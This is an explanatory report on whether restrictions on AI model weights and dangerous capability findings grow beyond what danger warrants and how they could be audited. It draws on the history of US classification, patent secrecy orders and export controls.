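# Do restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities and model weights grow over time, and how can they be audited?

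## What is restricted, who restricts it, and what upward drift means

Companies that build advanced AI models withhold some models and test findings from the public, and governments keep parts of their own testing secret. In December 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They had told the US government and were consulting it on "what to disclose and when".

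They gave no date for ending this restriction, though several are plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities aim to complete the wider upgrade by the start of 2031, as the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. Someone else may find the same weaknesses before either date. Who will decide when the restriction ends, and on what evidence, remains an open question.

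### Model weights and capability information

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with trained weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model unmonitored without paying for its training, and needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture.

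An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor use, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can train it further to remove its safeguards and pass the result on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of weights as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. A leak has the same effect as a release. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

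This gives developers a reason to hold back when in doubt, since they can correct a mistaken restriction but not a mistaken release. But lifting a restriction later doesn't make up for the years that researchers and defenders went without the weights. Tse and colleagues note that some research into the inner workings of models requires the weights, and that defenders can run and adapt open-weight models on their own machines. A mistaken restriction will also stay in place unless someone is responsible for reviewing it.

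Capability information is knowledge of what a model can do, how its testers found out, or what dangerous findings it produced. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, identified four kinds of hazardous material that testing can generate:

- results, which may show that some new attack is possible
- datasets of test questions, on which another party could train a model to acquire the ability
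- elicitation techniques, meaning the prompts and extra training that bring out an ability the model did not show at first
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous, in order to study them

The first three are capability information, and the last concerns weights. Testers also have a reason for secrecy unrelated to weapons. If developers train a model on the test questions, it can pass the test without being any safer, so Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private. But they want developers to report evaluation results to regulators, other developers and scientists. Under one policy they sketch, developers would tell each other when a model passes a high danger threshold but withhold the details until the model is deployed.

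Information, like weights, is hard to take back, but it goes stale differently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers a related subject, the know-how for building models, and its idea of "shelf life" applies here too. Shelf life concerns how long an insight will stay useful as the field advances and how long it will be before another party discovers it independently. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A restriction protects very little once the information it covers is well past its shelf life.

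### Four forms of restriction

Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret, with legal penalties for disclosure. Officials decide what to mark. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified test of the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order rules out mandatory licensing of models, as The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains, so the test is secret, but developers can still release the model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that a secret test keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified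 summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

An export control requires a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Governments write the list of controlled items, exporters work out whether their products are on it, and licensing officials grant or refuse each application. Unlike a classified item, an export-controlled item may be on open sale at home, because the restriction depends on who is receiving the item and where.

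A developer can also decide on its own to withhold a model or a finding, or to release it only to vetted users, which is known as trusted access, and it can reverse that decision without anyone's permission. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that identified thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Executive Order 14409 gives the government a role in these decisions when developers opt in. Federal agencies get access to a covered model for up to 30 days before wider release and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government could use such a role against companies it has quarrelled with. The government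 also has a role in the joint decision on the cryptography findings, because the companies restricted access themselves but consult it about disclosure.

Redaction is the removal of passages from a report before publication. The publisher usually decides what to remove, as when a developer redacts its own safety report or an agency redacts records it releases. The publisher is often also the subject of the report, so it may have a conflict of interest when judging what readers need to know. Honestly marked redactions are easier to count than findings a company never mentions, because they show readers that something is missing.

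Several forms of restriction can cover the same item. An agency might classify a test result that the developer is also withholding and has cut from its published report. Declassifying that result would not oblige the developer to publish it, so anyone who wants to know when the restrictions end has to check each one separately.

### Drift, and growth that danger warrants

Upward drift is growth in the scope, strictness or duration of restrictions beyond what increased danger explains. Scope is which items are restricted and what share they make up of all the items that could be. Strictness is how few people may have an item and on what conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for know-how, which come close to a ready-made scale of strictness. At the upper levels, a company might have to limit its researchers' travel and communication. Duration is how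 long a restriction lasts.

The measures can move in different directions, so a single verdict that "restrictions are growing" can hide some of the changes. The period of government access requested before release fell from 90 days in an early draft of Executive Order 14409 to 30 days in the signed order. A developer could also make its restrictions less strict but wider in scope by opening a withheld model to trusted users and putting its weaker models under the same regime.

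The clause about danger largely determines what the definition covers, and it is also the hardest part to apply. Shevlane and colleagues describe each generation of models as coming closer to those that could pose extreme risks. If they are right, a developer that never changed its rule would still restrict more each year, because more of its models and findings would fall under it. For example, a company cannot withhold thousands of software vulnerabilities until it has a model that can find them.

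The danger of releasing a model can also fall while the restriction on it stays the same. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a comparison that OpenAI made before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. On that measure, withholding the closed model's weights denied a would-be attacker little once the open model was available. The closed model was no safer than before, but its release could add less harm because a near-substitute was already in circulation. One test is a narrow basis for a release decision, but any assessment of whether a restriction has outlasted its reason has to include such comparisons.

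Over-restriction means withholding an item whose release would do more good than harm, and under-restriction means releasing an item that should have been withheld. People can disagree about a case simply because they are judging it at different times. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, unrelated to the findings it withheld in December. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there had been "little reason to keep it secret for so long", since the main result had no immediate implications for online security. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers who had reviewed the work called the attack completely impractical.

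That is a fair argument that the result was over-restricted, at least towards the end of the delay. But Anthropic also said it had tested whether the result could be extended into a practical threat, and a company does not know how dangerous a result is until it has finished such a test. A reviewer should judge the original decision by what the holder knew at the time, but use what is known today to decide whether the restriction should continue.

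### What a count can and cannot show

The obvious way to look for drift is to count restricted items and see whether the number rises. A simple accounting rule shows what such a count contains. In a steady state, when as many items leave each year as enter,

items held = items added per year × average years held.

Queueing theorists call this rule Little's law. If an agency adds 200 items a year and restricts each for 25 years, it will eventually hold 5,000. The average in the rule is the full time an item spends under restriction, not the average age of the items currently held, which in this example is about 12.5 years.

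Now suppose the total settles at 10,000 instead. Very different histories lead there (the figures are invented for illustration):

| What changed | Items added per year | Average years held | Items held in steady state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 200 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous findings doubled, same rule | 400 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Officials began restricting harmless findings too | 400 | 25 | 10,000 |
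| Officials released each item later | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |

Restricting harmless findings is drift in scope, and releasing items later is drift in duration unless they now stay dangerous for longer. A doubling in dangerous findings is not drift. All three histories produce the same total. An observer who also knows how many items are added each year and how long they are held can identify the late releases. The doubling in dangerous findings and the widened rule still look identical, with 400 items added a year and held for 25 years. To distinguish them, someone has to examine the items and judge how dangerous they are. The table also doesn't measure strictness, because it counts an item once whether ten people or ten thousand may see it.

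The same problem is worse for covered frontier models. If their number doubled next year, models might have become better at hacking, or officials might have lowered the threshold. Because the threshold is classified, an outsider could not tell which, even with a complete list of covered models.

The rule can also mislead when applied to a young system. An agency that starts with an empty store, adds 200 items a year and holds each for 25 years will have 1,000 items after five years and 2,000 after ten, even if its policy never changes. Many restrictions on AI models and findings are only a few years old, so we should expect the total to rise for now even with a constant rule and constant danger. A store may also never reach a steady state. If officials never release ten of each year's 200 items, the total will keep growing by ten a year even after the first 25 years.

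### Two purposes of an audit

An audit for breaches checks whether a secret has leaked or could leak. RAND's work serves this purpose. Its 2024 report covers the theft of model weights, and the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogues 44 ways an adversary might obtain know-how. The later study leaves open which insights deserve protection, but sets out the security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given adversary.

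An audit for need asks whether a restricted item should still be restricted. An organisation can do well on this audit and badly on a security audit, or the reverse. A store that has never leaked may be full of harmless documents, and a leak can remove the need for a restriction because the people it was meant to keep out now have the item. Upward drift is a question of need, so a security audit will not reveal it.

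An audit for need also has to examine items that have already been released. If it reviews only restricted items, it can find unnecessary restrictions but will miss items that should have been restricted. An auditor needs to check for both kinds of mistake to judge whether the threshold for restriction is right, even though released weights cannot be recalled.

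## Why restrictions might grow, and why they might shrink

An auditor who finds that more items are restricted than before still has to work out why, and people who have studied secrecy disagree about what to expect. Critics of government classification argue that restrictions grow by default, whether or not the danger does. People who worry about dangerous technology mostly expect restrictions to grow too, but because they expect the dangers to increase. Others expect restrictions to weaken as competitors catch up and secrets leak.

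### Growth by default

The Moynihan Commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, gave the fullest statement of the first position. Congress set it up in the 1990s to study government secrecy. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) treats secrecy as a form of regulation, but one whose extent and content the public cannot know. The Commission accepted that some secrets save lives, but it predicted that the system, including its bad parts, would "perpetuate itself absent outside intervention".

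Restrictions might grow largely because officials can expect punishment for releasing something harmful but no consequences for withholding something harmless. The Coolidge Committee noticed this in the Pentagon in the 1950s. *Reducing Overclassification* (Brennan Center, 2011), by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro, traces the same finding through half a century of later inquiries and explains why the imbalance lasts. After an attack, investigators can look for the person who approved a release, but the harm from withholding falls on many people, and nobody is likely to trace it to one decision. Presidents since Nixon have threatened officials who over-classify with increasingly severe penalties, yet Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had lost a job or the authority to classify for doing so.

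An example shows how this can lead a conscientious official to the wrong decision (all the figures are invented). A government laboratory has found a weakness in a widely used AI model. Publishing it would let users protect themselves, which is worth $5 million to society. There is a 2% chance that an attacker will use the publication to do $50 million of damage. Society's expected gain from release is

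$5 million − 2% × $50 million = $4 million.

The official who decides faces a different sum. If an attack follows, she loses her career, which she values at $200,000. Publishing earns her a little credit, worth $1,000. If she withholds the finding, nothing happens to her. Her expected gain from release is

$1,000 − 2% × $200,000 = −$3,000,

so she withholds it.

Society does best if she releases every such finding with less than a 10% chance of causing the damage ($5 million ÷ $50 million), but she will release only those with less than a 0.5% chance ($1,000 ÷ $200,000). Her threshold may be even lower, because secrecy can bring rewards. Goitein and Shapiro repeat the story of a general who read only papers marked "Top Secret". An author who wanted that general's attention would have a reason to use the stamp.

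Offices also have no financial reason to limit classification. Lin (2015), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, points out that an office pays nothing to classify a document, and people overuse what is free. He proposed charging offices for each classified word. In his illustration, a document with 450 secret words at 5 units each and 200 top-secret words at 50 units each would cost 12,250 units. An office that spent less than its classification budget could use the savings for other things.

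The evidence for the blame model is mostly testimony from committees and former officials. The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification* comes closer to a test. In it, a former intelligence officer recalls disciplining subordinates who mishandled classified material, even by accident, but never anyone who over-classified it. During the officer's last year in Afghanistan, the agency rated its deployed staff on writing reports at the lowest possible classification so that allies could read them, and the officer then deliberately wrote them that way. This is one person's experience of one agency, but it suggests that classifiers respond when the incentive changes.

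Unequal blame explains why officials restrict too much, but not why they would restrict more each year, since an official with a threshold of 0.5% this year may well have the same threshold next year. The critics need other mechanisms to explain growth, and copying is the best documented. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* reports that 94% of classification actions over six years were derivative, meaning that someone reused material from a marked document or applied a guide. An estimated three million people could do this, and many of them did not realise that they were classifying anything. If a wrongly marked paper supplies text for three others, and each of those for three more, copying spreads the error to twelve more papers, and correcting the first doesn't correct the rest.

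Copied markings can also remain in use after the rule behind them is abolished. President Clinton's 1995 classification order abolished a marking that left the release date to the originating agency. The Moynihan Commission's *Overview* records that well over a year later, nearly every NSA intelligence report the Commission saw still carried the marking. The agency had put off updating its computers because it expected more changes and wanted to pay for them all at once.

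Restrictions can also grow when people argue that harmless pieces of information reveal a secret once combined. In 1986 the US government proposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" information, because adversaries with easy access to several databases might assemble technical secrets from public material. A public outcry quickly ended the proposal, but the phrase stayed in use. A decade later, the Moynihan Commission counted at least 52 protective markings on unclassified information.

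The argument is sometimes correct, but it has no natural limit, because almost any fact could be the missing piece and a reviewer who sees only one piece cannot rule that out. Reese (2024), in *Open-Source Intelligence and the Challenges of Overclassification*, describes officials who wanted to classify reports drawn entirely from public sources in case they revealed what American intelligence wanted to know. He replies that nobody would be surprised to learn of American interest in a Chinese nuclear facility. A developer could make the same argument for withholding a model's test scores, its prompts and a description of its training, each harmless alone. A reviewer can limit the argument by asking which combination the holder of the information fears and whether the other pieces are already public.

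Secrecy also keeps information from people who would notice mistakes. A Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded in 1970 that classifying technical information might do more harm than good by stifling criticism. The rules forbid officials to classify information merely to hide an error or an embarrassment. But Goitein and Shapiro found no mechanism for enforcing the ban, and officials can avoid it by naming even a remote security reason.

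Finally, someone has to decide to lift a restriction, and that person faces the same unequal blame as the official who imposed it, so restricted items can pile up even when the rule doesn't change. In 1957, an earlier commission described American security programmes as "temporary" measures against Soviet agents. Forty years later, the Moynihan Commission found many of them still in place after the Soviet threat had gone. The Joint Security Commission had complained in 1994, in *Classification Management*, that security rules were multiplying while "remaining unrelated to the threat". Most of the Moynihan Commission's own proposals were never carried out, according to Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*.

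One weakness of the first position is that nobody knows how much classification is unnecessary. In estimates collected by the Moynihan Commission, the government's own overseers put it at between 1% and 10% of documents, while the staff of two House subcommittees put it at about 90%. Cuillier (2023), who says he has watched "secrecy creep" for decades, repeats the 90% figure in *Overclassification overkill* but gives no measurement behind it. The Moynihan Commission also reported that classification actions had fallen to their lowest level since counting began in 1979, so growth by default cannot mean growth every year. The fall is consistent with the position only if the pressure to classify less came from outside the offices that do the classifying.

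In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to stop trying to eliminate all risk, because the attempt "encourages over-classification". But the Federation of American Scientists replied that such advice rarely includes an example of something that an official avoiding risk would classify but one managing risk would release. Without examples, each official can describe existing practice as risk management.

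### Growth because danger grows

The second position does not depend on officials being timid. Some true information helps people do harm, and a field that keeps producing more powerful technology will produce more of that information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the idea its usual name, and defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that can cause harm or enable a person to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher, contrasted this idea with a common presumption in favour of knowledge, and warned that people easily overlook such hazards because they are subtler than physical threats.

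*Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the kinds of hazard he distinguished. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something potent, even if people already know about it.

Different kinds of information hazard call for different restrictions. In the cryptography case of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the working methods, which were a data hazard. But they had to reveal that weaknesses existed in order to warn anyone, so they accepted some idea hazard and attention hazard. Restricting the methods can still be useful after the general idea is public.

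Reese notes that American secrets published by WikiLeaks remained classified, so government analysts could not treat them as public material. This practice looks absurd on the first position. Someone who believes in attention hazards could defend it by arguing that an official release would point readers to the documents that matter. That may be right for a few documents, but as a general policy it would keep every leaked secret classified forever.

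For AI, the most developed version of the second position appears in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI development even if they see no need for restraint today, because they may one day decide to use it. He assumes that restraint would mean banning training runs above a certain amount of computing power, with inspectors verifying the ban in monitored data centres.

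That plan works for training because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train. Once trained, though, the model can run on a cluster of only a few chips, so if a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters too. If its weights become public, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. He therefore rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but rates the political influence of AI companies, another threat to restraint, as reversible. His class of dangerous models includes those that could substantially help to build a catastrophic system and those that someone could modify to do so.

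Barnett adds that nobody can see the point of no return in advance, and governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed it, so he advises them to act early. He also wants developers to report their models' capabilities to governments and wants legal protection for employees who speak up, since a government that knows nothing about a model cannot decide to restrain it. His argument therefore supports tighter control of weights but more sharing of information about capabilities, at least with governments.

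### How long irreversibility can justify withholding

A choice that cannot be undone is a good reason to wait, but waiting has to achieve something. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year over the next ten years. There is a 5% chance that release would instead cause a disaster costing 100 units. Releasing today is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Now suppose a year of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous. The developer gives up a year of benefits and then releases the model only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, which is much better than releasing immediately, even though immediate release looked worthwhile on balance. Economists call the gain from waiting option value, and it is the soundest part of the argument from irreversibility.

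The gain from waiting comes entirely from the test. If the developer waits a year and learns nothing, release is then worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55, which is less than releasing immediately. The test also has to be fast enough. With these numbers, waiting five years for a result is barely better than releasing immediately (0.95 × 5 = 4.75), and waiting six years is worse (0.95 × 4 = 3.8).

The result depends on the chance of disaster. At 20%, immediate release is worth 8 − 20 = −12, so the developer should withhold the weights for as long as that estimate stands, even if no test is possible. In that case, the expected harm justifies the restriction. Anyone who supports the restriction needs to justify the estimate, and to reconsider it when defences improve or someone else releases a similar model.

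So irreversibility justifies withholding a model until more is known, as long as someone is trying to find out. Justifying indefinite withholding also requires an estimate of how likely and how large the harm is. Barnett's point about invisible thresholds casts doubt on whether tests can settle the matter. If they can't, waiting for their results has little value, and the case for restriction again depends on the estimate of harm. A government that withholds a model because it might be past an invisible threshold should at least say what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise, outsiders won't be able to distinguish its policy from growth by default.

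### Erosion under competition and leakage

People who expect restrictions to shrink usually cite financial incentives first. A company that withholds a model it has already paid to train gives up sales, whereas an official earns nothing by releasing a document. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint on development, because their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and see great personal reward in building it.

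Revenue loosens some restrictions more than others, though. A company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights, and usually has good reason to. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, judges that a developer who gave away the weights and design of a leading model without conditions would be committing "financial suicide", or at the very least handing competitors a huge advantage. Publishing dangerous findings seldom brings in any money, so a company loses little by withholding them, and an employee who wants to publish them faces much the same unequal blame as the official in the example above. Commercial pressure should therefore loosen restrictions on model access first and restrictions on findings last, if at all.

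In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom discussed other reasons for companies to be open. Good researchers want to publish, for instance, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire them. He thought more openness would probably be beneficial in the short and medium term because it spreads useful technology faster. In the long term, he worried that it would tighten the race between developers and leave the leader less time to slow down for safety. On that view, the erosion of restrictions is itself dangerous, because the leading developer cannot pause for long if everyone else has the same technology.

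Rivals can also make a restriction pointless by matching the restricted model. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones, and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If costs fell at the same rate, matching a model that took $100 million to train would cost about $410,000 after five years at the slow rate, or about $28,000 after two years at the fast rate. Kembery cites an estimated thousandfold fall over five years, or roughly fourfold a year, and cautions that progress may run into unforeseen ceilings. A restriction on weights might therefore be useful for two years or for ten, and its holder can't know which at the start.

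Training costs don't protect a withheld finding, and other people may make the same discovery. Suppose five other groups are working on a problem, and each has a 20% chance per year of reaching the result a company is withholding. The chance that none of them has reached it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, after one year and 11% after two. This calculation assumes the groups are independent. Groups that read the same papers and use the same tools are more likely to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that none of them has found the result. The second group to make the discovery may also keep it secret, in which case the restriction no longer protects anything and nobody outside the two groups can tell.

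Theft has the same effect. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints, so a developer who deletes a model cannot prove that every copy is gone.

All of these pressures make a restriction less effective, but the rule itself can remain in force. The WikiLeaks documents were still legally secret even when anyone could read them. Leaks may even strengthen the rule. The Moynihan Commission observed that more secrecy brings more leaks, and quoted the philosopher Sissela Bok's remark that governments respond to leaks by shoring up secrecy. A study that counts rules could therefore show growth in years when outsiders can obtain far more of the restricted material.

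### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Whether the erosion is bad depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the released information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, compares how much publication helps each side. Attackers gain little if they already had the knowledge or lack the skill to use it, and defenders gain little if no good fix exists or if the fix is slow or costly to spread.

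Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the maker can write a patch and send it to everyone. They warned against assuming that publishing AI research has the same effect. If a model makes fraud more persuasive, for example, no patch can make people harder to deceive.

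Their framework also shows how the balance can change while a finding stays the same. Replacing the affected encryption would fix the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, but it will take years. Publishing the methods before most organisations have finished would help attackers more than defenders. Publishing them afterwards would give attackers much less to use, though encrypted messages already intercepted would remain exposed. The case for publication also becomes stronger once the likely attackers have rediscovered or stolen the methods, because secrecy then mainly keeps the methods from defenders.

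### Telling the positions apart

All three positions are consistent with a year in which both danger and restrictions increase. The first two predict it, and someone who expects restrictions to erode can say that the new ones have not yet had time to fail. A rising number of restrictions during rapid AI progress is therefore weak evidence for any of the three positions. Better evidence comes from cases in which danger and commercial pressure change independently.

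| Event | Growth by default | Growth because danger grows | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix reaches nearly everyone and no outsider asks for release | The restriction stays | The holder lifts it | It stays until release pays or someone else publishes |
| A rival sells a comparable model under similar safeguards | The restriction stays | It stays, because the danger has hardly changed | The holder loosens it to keep customers |
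| The danger rises | The holder tightens the restriction | The holder tightens it | The holder tightens it only if this costs few sales |

If the first position is right, restrictions will stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, until an outsider intervenes with a deadline, a lawsuit or an order. If the second is right, holders will lift restrictions unprompted when danger falls, and a fresh reviewer would agree with most of the restrictions that remain. If the erosion view is right, the timing of releases will follow rivals' launches more closely than the holder's own safety tests, and outsiders will often have an equivalent before the holder lifts the restriction.

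A rival's launch cleanly tests the second position against the third only if the rival keeps its safeguards. If the rival publishes its model's weights, releasing a similar model becomes less dangerous while the commercial pressure to release it rises, so both positions predict that the holder will loosen its restriction.

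## What happened under older secrecy and export rules

Restrictions on AI models and findings are too new to show whether anyone lifts them once the reason for them has gone. Two older American restrictions, government classification and secrecy orders on patents, have long but flawed statistical records. The US government loosened its export controls on encryption and fast computers within about ten years, so those controls offer some evidence of what leads a government to loosen a restriction.

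### How many secrets officials create

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system and reports to the president each year. For decades it published totals for two kinds of decisions. In an original classification decision, an official makes a piece of information secret for the first time. Only designated officials can do this (there were 2,215 in 2016), and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, according to ISOO's *Report to the President* for 2016. A derivative decision reuses information that is already classified. If an official decides that the range of a new radar is secret, that is one original decision, and a hundred later memos that mention the range are a hundred derivative decisions.

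The table gives totals for selected fiscal years, which end on 30 September. Some totals come from ISOO's reports. Others come from summaries of those reports by the National Archives, the National Coalition for History and Price (2015), in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Source |
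|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1995 | 167,840 | 3,411,665 | ISOO |
| 1996 | 105,163 | 5,684,462 | ISOO |
| 2001 | 260,678 | 32,760,209 | ISOO |
| 2003 | 234,052 | 13,993,968 | ISOO |
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15,294,087 | ISOO |
| 2009 | 183,224 | 54,651,765 | National Archives |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77,515,636 | Price |
| 2015 | 53,425 | 52,778,354 | National Coalition for History |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | ISOO |
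| 2017 | 58,501 | over 49 million | ISOO |

The number of original classification decisions has risen and fallen widely. Agencies reported 2,030,770 in 1987 (Information Security Oversight Office, *FY 1987 Report to the President*) and 92% fewer in 1995, after the Cold War. The number then rose by a factor of two and a half between 1996 and 2001. Fiscal 2001 ended nineteen days after the attacks of 11 September, so almost all of that rise came before them. By 2016 the number was 89% below its 2004 level and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), the lowest since record-keeping began in 1980.

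The number of facts worth protecting probably did not fall by nine-tenths in those twelve years. Original decisions fell partly because fewer officials could make them, but each official also made fewer, about 18 in 2016 compared with 88 in 2004. The Federation thought the fall probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy under President Obama, who issued a new classification order in December 2009. Such a reduction counts against the simplest claim that secrecy grows by default. It fits the Moynihan Commission's view that the system grows unless someone outside it intervenes, if a president counts as outside the offices that classify information.

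Agencies reported about 20 derivative classification decisions for each original one in 1995, and about 1,400 in 2016. In *Executive Office Reports That Classification Is Declining*, the Project On Government Oversight expected fewer original decisions to lead eventually to fewer derivative ones, since each derivative decision has to trace back to an original. The derivative total did fall after 2014, but it depends heavily on how many documents and emails officials write, so it can rise even in a year when they make no new information secret.

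### How agencies made the estimates, and why they stopped

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) regarded the count of original classification decisions as fairly exact, because so few people made them. Nobody could count the tens of millions of derivative classification decisions, so agencies counted a sample and scaled it up. In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department's survey had omitted classified documents created in the secretary of state's own office. When the Federation of American Scientists (2016) asked William Cira, ISOO's acting director, about the omission, he was not especially troubled. He acknowledged that almost no agency had a trained statistician for the work, but said that agencies had applied the same method consistently for a very long time. The Federation concluded that a rough trend might still be visible.

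An invented example shows when that defence works. Suppose an agency finds 400 classified documents in a two-week sample and multiplies by 26 to report 10,400 for the year, but misses an office that produces another 100 every two weeks. The true total is 13,000, so the report is 20% too low. If every office grows at the same rate, the reported trend is still right. But if only the missed office doubles its output, the true total rises to 15,600 and the agency reports no change.

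The method also changed more than Cira suggested. In 2009 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) began asking agencies to estimate all their classified electronic material, and the National Archives attributed most of that year's rise in derivative decisions to more accurate data. The jump from 15 million in 2004 to 55 million in 2009 is therefore weak evidence of more secrecy. ISOO's summaries of its own series are also inconsistent. Its *2017 Report to the President* calls that year's fall in derivative decisions the first in four years, but earlier reports recorded falls of 3% in 2014 and 32% in 2015.

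The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) dropped both totals from its next report, the *2018 Report to the President*. Its director, Mark Bradley, wrote that he had examined the agencies' data and concluded that his office needed new methods that were uniform and accurate. This was a fair criticism of the derivative estimates but a weaker reason for dropping the original count, which ISOO had called closely tracked and "more exact" a year earlier. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) lists other figures that the report omitted, including the cost of the classification system, which had reached $18.39 billion in 2017. The new report was 12 pages long, down from 69 the year before.

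Bradley promised better measures after a multi-year project. In *ISOO's FY 2019 Annual Report*, from the Information Security Oversight Office, he defended a move to narrower inspections as cheaper and more useful. In 2023, Cuillier still put the number of records classified each year at about 50 million, close to the last published total. Rough figures with a stated margin of error would have served outsiders better than none.

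Even a perfect yearly count of original classification decisions would not show how long the secrets last. In 2016 officials set a period of ten years or less in 30% of these decisions, which left about 27,500 with longer periods. In 2017 they made 49% more decisions but set the short period in 66% of them, so the number with longer periods fell to about 19,900. Neither year's total measures how much classified information the government holds, which also depends on declassification, including automatic declassification at 25 years. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) reports that Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that classified information had increased significantly over the past 50 years. That could be true even though the number of original decisions fell for much of that period.

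### Patent secrecy orders and the annual renewal rule

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency can ask for a secrecy order on a patent application if publishing it would be "detrimental to national security". The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. It expires after a year unless the government renews it, though *Invention Secrecy Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes an exception for war and national emergency.

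This makes the orders a good test of whether compulsory yearly review, a popular remedy, keeps restrictions from growing over time. If officials keep restrictions only because nobody makes them reconsider, they should drop the old ones when they have to decide every year. The Patent Office has released the totals to Steven Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, and to the Federation of American Scientists, where he published many of them. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the more recent ones.

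| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year's end | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2006 | 108 | 81 | 4,942 | Aftergood |
| 2009 | 103 | 45 | 5,081 | Aftergood |
| 2013 | 139 | 21 | 5,445 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2015 | 95 | 36 | 5,579 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2016 | 121 | 20 | 5,680 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 | Federation of American Scientists |
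| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | Aftergood |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | Aftergood |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | Aftergood |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | Aftergood |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | Aftergood |

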